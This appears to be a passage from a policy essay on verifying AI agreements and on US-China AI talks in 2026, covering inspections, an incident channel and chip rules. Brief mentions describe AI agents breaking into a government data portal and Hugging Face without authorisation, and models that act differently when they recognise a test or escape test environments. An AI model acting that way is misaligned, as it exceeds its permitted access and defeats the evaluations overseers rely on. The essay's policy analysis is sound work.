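A single hidden run would make a state's claim to have stopped false, so inspectors have to rule out activity on every chip it has, including chips they don't know about, and keep checking. A finding, by contrast, concerns one model, and one good demonstration can prove that model dangerous. Proving a model safe is much harder, because the testers may have failed to draw out its abilities.

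A state can often check a rival's finding by repeating the test on its own models, so each government can raise its estimate of the risk without showing the other its data centres. But repeating the test does not assure either government that the other will hold back.

Some rules require both kinds of check. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that bars developers from widely releasing a model until tests show that any risk from weapons of mass destruction is manageable. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer tested the same model it released, and experts would have to agree that the tests measured the danger. Baker and colleagues warn that even a perfectly verified limit on computing power or test scores may not address the risk that led governments to adopt it. Scher and Thiergart think testing is still so immature that many important properties of AI systems may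 remain impossible to verify, even on secure hardware.

### Whether partial checks are enough

Sceptics can find support in the proposals themselves. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that states could probably get around the hardware methods until engineers made substantial progress. AI companies may also find ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips before the monitoring equipment is ready.

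Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If governments wanted an agreement badly enough, inspectors could live at the data centres while engineers built something less intrusive. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also examines what agreements states could verify. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says an ideal scheme would protect both sides' most important secrets. Resident inspectors would fall far short of that ideal, though governments that feared a disaster more than espionage might accept them. Their presence would also not help find hidden chips.

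Checks can still be useful when they aren't conclusive. Suppose a government is unsure whether its rival is withholding information, and the random inspections in Shavit's example find nothing for a year. The more likely a cheater would be to use unlisted chips, which the inspections can't catch, the less this result should reassure the government.

| Chance that a cheater would use unlisted chips | Confidence that the rival is holding back |
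|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 55% |

In the earlier race with a 30% risk of disaster, a state needed about 58% confidence to hold back. The inspections provide that much confidence in the first two rows but not in the third, which may be the most realistic because a state that planned to cheat would know which chips the inspectors could choose. If there is also a 20% chance that a whistleblower would expose either kind of run, and nobody comes forward, that silence alone would raise confidence only from 50% to 56%. Combined with the inspections in the third row, it would raise confidence to 60%, which is enough for the state to hold back even though neither check is enough alone.

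Coe and Vaynman's history supports this reply by showing that monitoring doesn't need to be perfect if it reveals nothing else of military value. The United States accepted the INF Treaty knowing that it might miss some violations. The same history is a reason for caution about treating a refusal as a sign of guilt, as Shavit does in comparing a state that won't cooperate with inspectors to a company that won't cooperate with auditors. Saddam refused access to his palaces when he had no weapons to hide there.

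The comparison with the INF Treaty is weakest if a small secret lead in AI could be decisive. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a state gains less by cheating. An AI agreement might likewise be easier to monitor if it left both states with strong systems than if it left them with none.

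## Incidents, summits and the official US–China dialogue in 2026

In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent praised Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, as a revolutionary step that would keep the United States ahead of China in AI. Anthropic said the model was very good at finding weaknesses in software. According to the Miami Herald, Bessent put the American lead at only three to six months but dismissed the idea that China was catching up quickly.

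By May Bessent was also treating such models as a danger. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed weaknesses in their software, and planned to do the same with smaller banks. He expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI.

The same finding therefore gave him reason both to race and to be careful. Chinese officials could do less with it, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models for download and Chinese engineers could not examine Mythos as American testers had examined DeepSeek's models. The officials had to rely on claims by Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for powerful AI.

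### The Beijing summit in May

President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two countries needed to work together to develop AI and improve its governance, according to China Daily.

Bessent described a narrower aim on 14 May, when he told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. He said in the same interview, reported in *Bessent: AI talks with China possible because of US lead* (2026), that the talks were possible because the United States was ahead. He also wanted to build American practices and values into the arrangements and spread them to the rest of the world, which Beijing was unlikely to welcome.

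Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole. She found that both used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the relationship.

Chinese interest in official talks predates Mythos. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for reviving them in January, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Mythos may have made American officials more willing to agree to talks.

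Bessent and Chinese commentators each attributed the talks to the other country's weakness. Asia Times (2026) reports that the commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

Neither claim is easy to test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 15% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores early in the year, 9% in May and 3% by October. If American willingness to talk depended on a large lead, it should have weakened over the year, but it grew. Benchmarks measure only part of a country's position in AI, though, and Bessent may have thought the lead was still comfortable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gave him more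 freedom to approve talks. If so, the actual gap may have mattered less than Trump's belief about it.

### The incident channel

During the summer, AI agents built with OpenAI's models took several unauthorised actions, including breaking into an Australian government data portal and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 20 September, during trade talks in New York, the two governments held their first official AI dialogue since Geneva. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) adds that China's commerce ministry described the dialogue as part of the trade consultation mechanism. Neither report mentions either side sharing a technical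 finding with the other.

Xi then visited Washington. The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House gave the American account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz quotes its terms in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's version.

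| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |
| Next exchange | In November | By November |

The two accounts match closely, which is good evidence that the governments agreed on these points. They differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". This may be only a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble if one government later argued that an accident involving an ordinary AI system fell outside the agreement.

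On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also said the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI, a position Washington had rejected a year earlier.

### What counts as an incident

Berkowitz points out that the September announcement did not explain which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Experts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.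 Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would distinguish accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly be told about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

A low reporting threshold would give officials regular practice and more information, but frequent reports might show a rival how capable a country's agents were and how poorly it controlled them. With a high threshold, years might pass before anyone used the channel, and the first call would come during an emergency. Chan has suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss a few incidents, including ones already public, before negotiating detailed reporting duties.

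Even with an agreed threshold, the government that receives a call has to decide whether to believe it. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

Suppose an American agent disrupts a Chinese power station, and Beijing at first sees a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. Suppose Washington would call to say it was an accident 90% of the time if it was one, and 60% of the time if it had ordered the attack. A call would then lower Beijing's estimate only to 22%. If Washington also shut the agent down in a way that Chinese engineers could confirm, and would do so 90% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after an attack, the estimate would fall below 5%. The channel would therefore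 be much more useful for sending hard evidence than assurances.

If a channel existed and Washington didn't call, Beijing's estimate would rise from 30% to 63%, because the silence would look suspicious. This would be dangerous if the American government didn't know about the accident because the private company running the agent hadn't reported it. Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also need technical staff to run the channel and a way to protect the sensitive information passing through it.

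### Who can judge a technical finding

Asia Society's June 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, argues that a useful dialogue faces an institutional obstacle as well as mistrust. Neither government has a single institution with the technical ability to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and control of diplomacy.

In the United States, the government's model testers work in the Commerce Department, but the Treasury leads the dialogue. Commerce also writes the export controls that Beijing most wants lifted. In China, much of the testing is done at research institutes such as Shanghai AI Lab, while the vice-premier who leads the dialogue oversees economic policy. The foreign ministry describes the talks to the public, and other ministries regulate AI companies.

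Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two sides discuss how to handle models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that such models can't escape. A delegation of trade officials would probably need engineers at home to check such a test. The engineers' result would then have to reach He Lifeng, and through him Xi, without losing the details that made it convincing. An American finding based on Chinese information would have to go from Commerce to the Treasury and the White House, and officials along the way might suspect a trick to loosen chip controls.

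*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each government send both senior officials and technical experts, partly because the delegations were mismatched in Geneva in 2024. It also recommends keeping export controls, rules on open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Excluding these topics would make the discussion easier to run, but it might remove Beijing's main reason to attend.

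Putting engineers in the delegations is much easier than building trust between the two governments, so if engineers still don't attend, that will be some evidence that the governments want something other than technical information from the talks. Engineers who do attend may have little influence on Trump or Xi. Chan thinks the talks' official status helps with this problem on the Chinese side, because approval from the top makes it safe for people lower down to engage.

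### Testing talks and new chip rules in November

Bessent's remarks of 10 November about exchanging testing practices went further than the September agreement, which mentioned only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. He also expected the governments to compare ways of keeping human judgment in command. He may have been describing a private agreement between the two sides, or stating what the Americans wanted.

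Six days later, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Remote access lets a company rent computing power over the internet without owning the chips. Global Times (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent was in charge of talking to China about AI risk, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that his department had also helped draft the latest restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

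Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) presented the result as an agreement on AI safety, based on a television interview with Trump. Neither government has published anything that goes as far as "minimum guardrails". In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account also includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but Global Times and The Straits Times report no mention of guardrails in it. The American government had not published an account by 20 November.

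Trump confirmed the general idea that day, telling reporters, "So, President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," after saying the technology might be "too super". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The leaders seem to have agreed that some limits would be desirable, but not on what those limits should be.

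The expert exchange, a promised comparison of testing practices, did not take place at the summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 21 November, says that the governments had confirmed the exchange for 27 November and had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person. They were again using the trade mechanism for the preparations.

### What changed and what stayed the same

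In September 2025 the Trump administration had no official AI dialogue with China. Over the next fourteen months it agreed to hold one and to set up an incident channel, and said it would compare ways of testing models. China had wanted official talks for longer, so its position changed less. But it accepted a channel about AI accidents, which could require it to admit embarrassing failures.

Neither government gave up anything important in the competition. Bessent said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). After Shenzhen, Trump said he would keep pushing for data centres in the United States and would penalise companies that built them abroad. He wanted to sell China only older chips and said he could accept selling it none. Chinese commentators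 said American restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become more self-sufficient, and those companies continued to narrow the gap.

A government gives up little by setting up a communication channel. The chip rules were riskier for Washington, because China might respond by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end later in November. Washington's riskier choices in 2026 are stronger evidence that it still wanted to win than its low-risk choices are evidence that it had become more cautious.

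Experts disagree about how much a dialogue can achieve under these conditions. Karson Elmgren, a researcher quoted in *The Economist*, thinks a common "ground truth" about AI may lead each government to act sensibly in parallel. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. But he also thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

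Their views are compatible if sensible action means precautions rather than a halt. A state that stops racing depends on its rival to stop too, but it may gain from a precaution whatever the rival does. In the worked example of two racing states, suppose one state tests its models more carefully, which slows it down but cuts the overall risk of disaster by a tenth. If the risk is 30%, the state gains as long as its chance of winning falls by less than about 8 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, the limit is about 1 point. A shared finding that raised both governments' estimates of the risk could therefore make both more careful, even if neither trusted the other and both kept racing.

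Repairing bank software is a precaution of this kind, and the Treasury began it without any agreement with Beijing. Elmgren's argument is much weaker for a pause, which requires confidence in the rival's conduct. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, doesn't think arms control is a suitable model at this stage. He says the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

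### Four explanations for the new willingness to talk

The US and Chinese governments decided in May to start talking but did not hold their first dialogue until September, so technical findings they shared there cannot explain the decision. Findings from unofficial meetings and published research could have reached them earlier, but no official has publicly named a finding from the other country as a reason for the talks.

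Each country's own tests and incidents fit the timing better, at least in Washington. Bessent was dealing with the dangers of Mythos when he announced the plan for a protocol. The summer's incidents came too late to explain the May agreement, but they came before the incident channel and closely resembled the accidents it was meant to handle. An American company's agents caused them, so they were a domestic warning for Washington. For Beijing they were technical information from abroad, even though nobody had disclosed them through diplomacy.

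Trade bargaining explains why the dialogue took place inside trade talks under the two countries' chief economic negotiators, but it explains the events of November less well. If China had offered cooperation on AI safety in return for chips, the new chip rules should have made it withdraw the offer. Instead, Xi called for closer coordination three days later, and the date for the expert exchange did not change. Washington had already refused to trade chips for safety commitments in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But China may have been waiting for a better moment to bargain. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing needed to keep Trump friendly to stop further export controls, and continuing the AI talks was an easy way to do so.

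Both leaders also wanted a visible success. They met three times in seven months, and each meeting produced an announcement about AI. Trump's party had just suffered setbacks in the midterm elections, and he described the Asian trip as a triumph although it produced few concrete results. This motive explains the vague promise of guardrails fairly well, but it is a weaker explanation for the detailed preparations for an expert meeting after the summit, when fewer people would be watching.

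These motives can operate together, and the public statements of 2026 are consistent with all of them. Other evidence could help to separate them:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Shared findings | A memo from after an exchange that cites the other side's test as a reason for a new rule or a delayed release |
| Own tests and incidents | A memo from before the exchange that makes the same case from domestic results |
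| Trade bargaining | Drafts in which AI commitments change along with chip licences, tariffs or rare earths |
| A visible success | An incident channel that still has no staff or definition of an incident months after the summit |

Governments may keep such memos and drafts secret for decades, but the trade explanation can be tested sooner. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it, and the new Congress that takes office that month may press for stricter chip controls. If the truce collapses and the engineers keep meeting, trade was probably not their governments' main reason for talking. If the meetings also stop, the trade explanation will look stronger, although a general breakdown in relations could end both the truce and the meetings.
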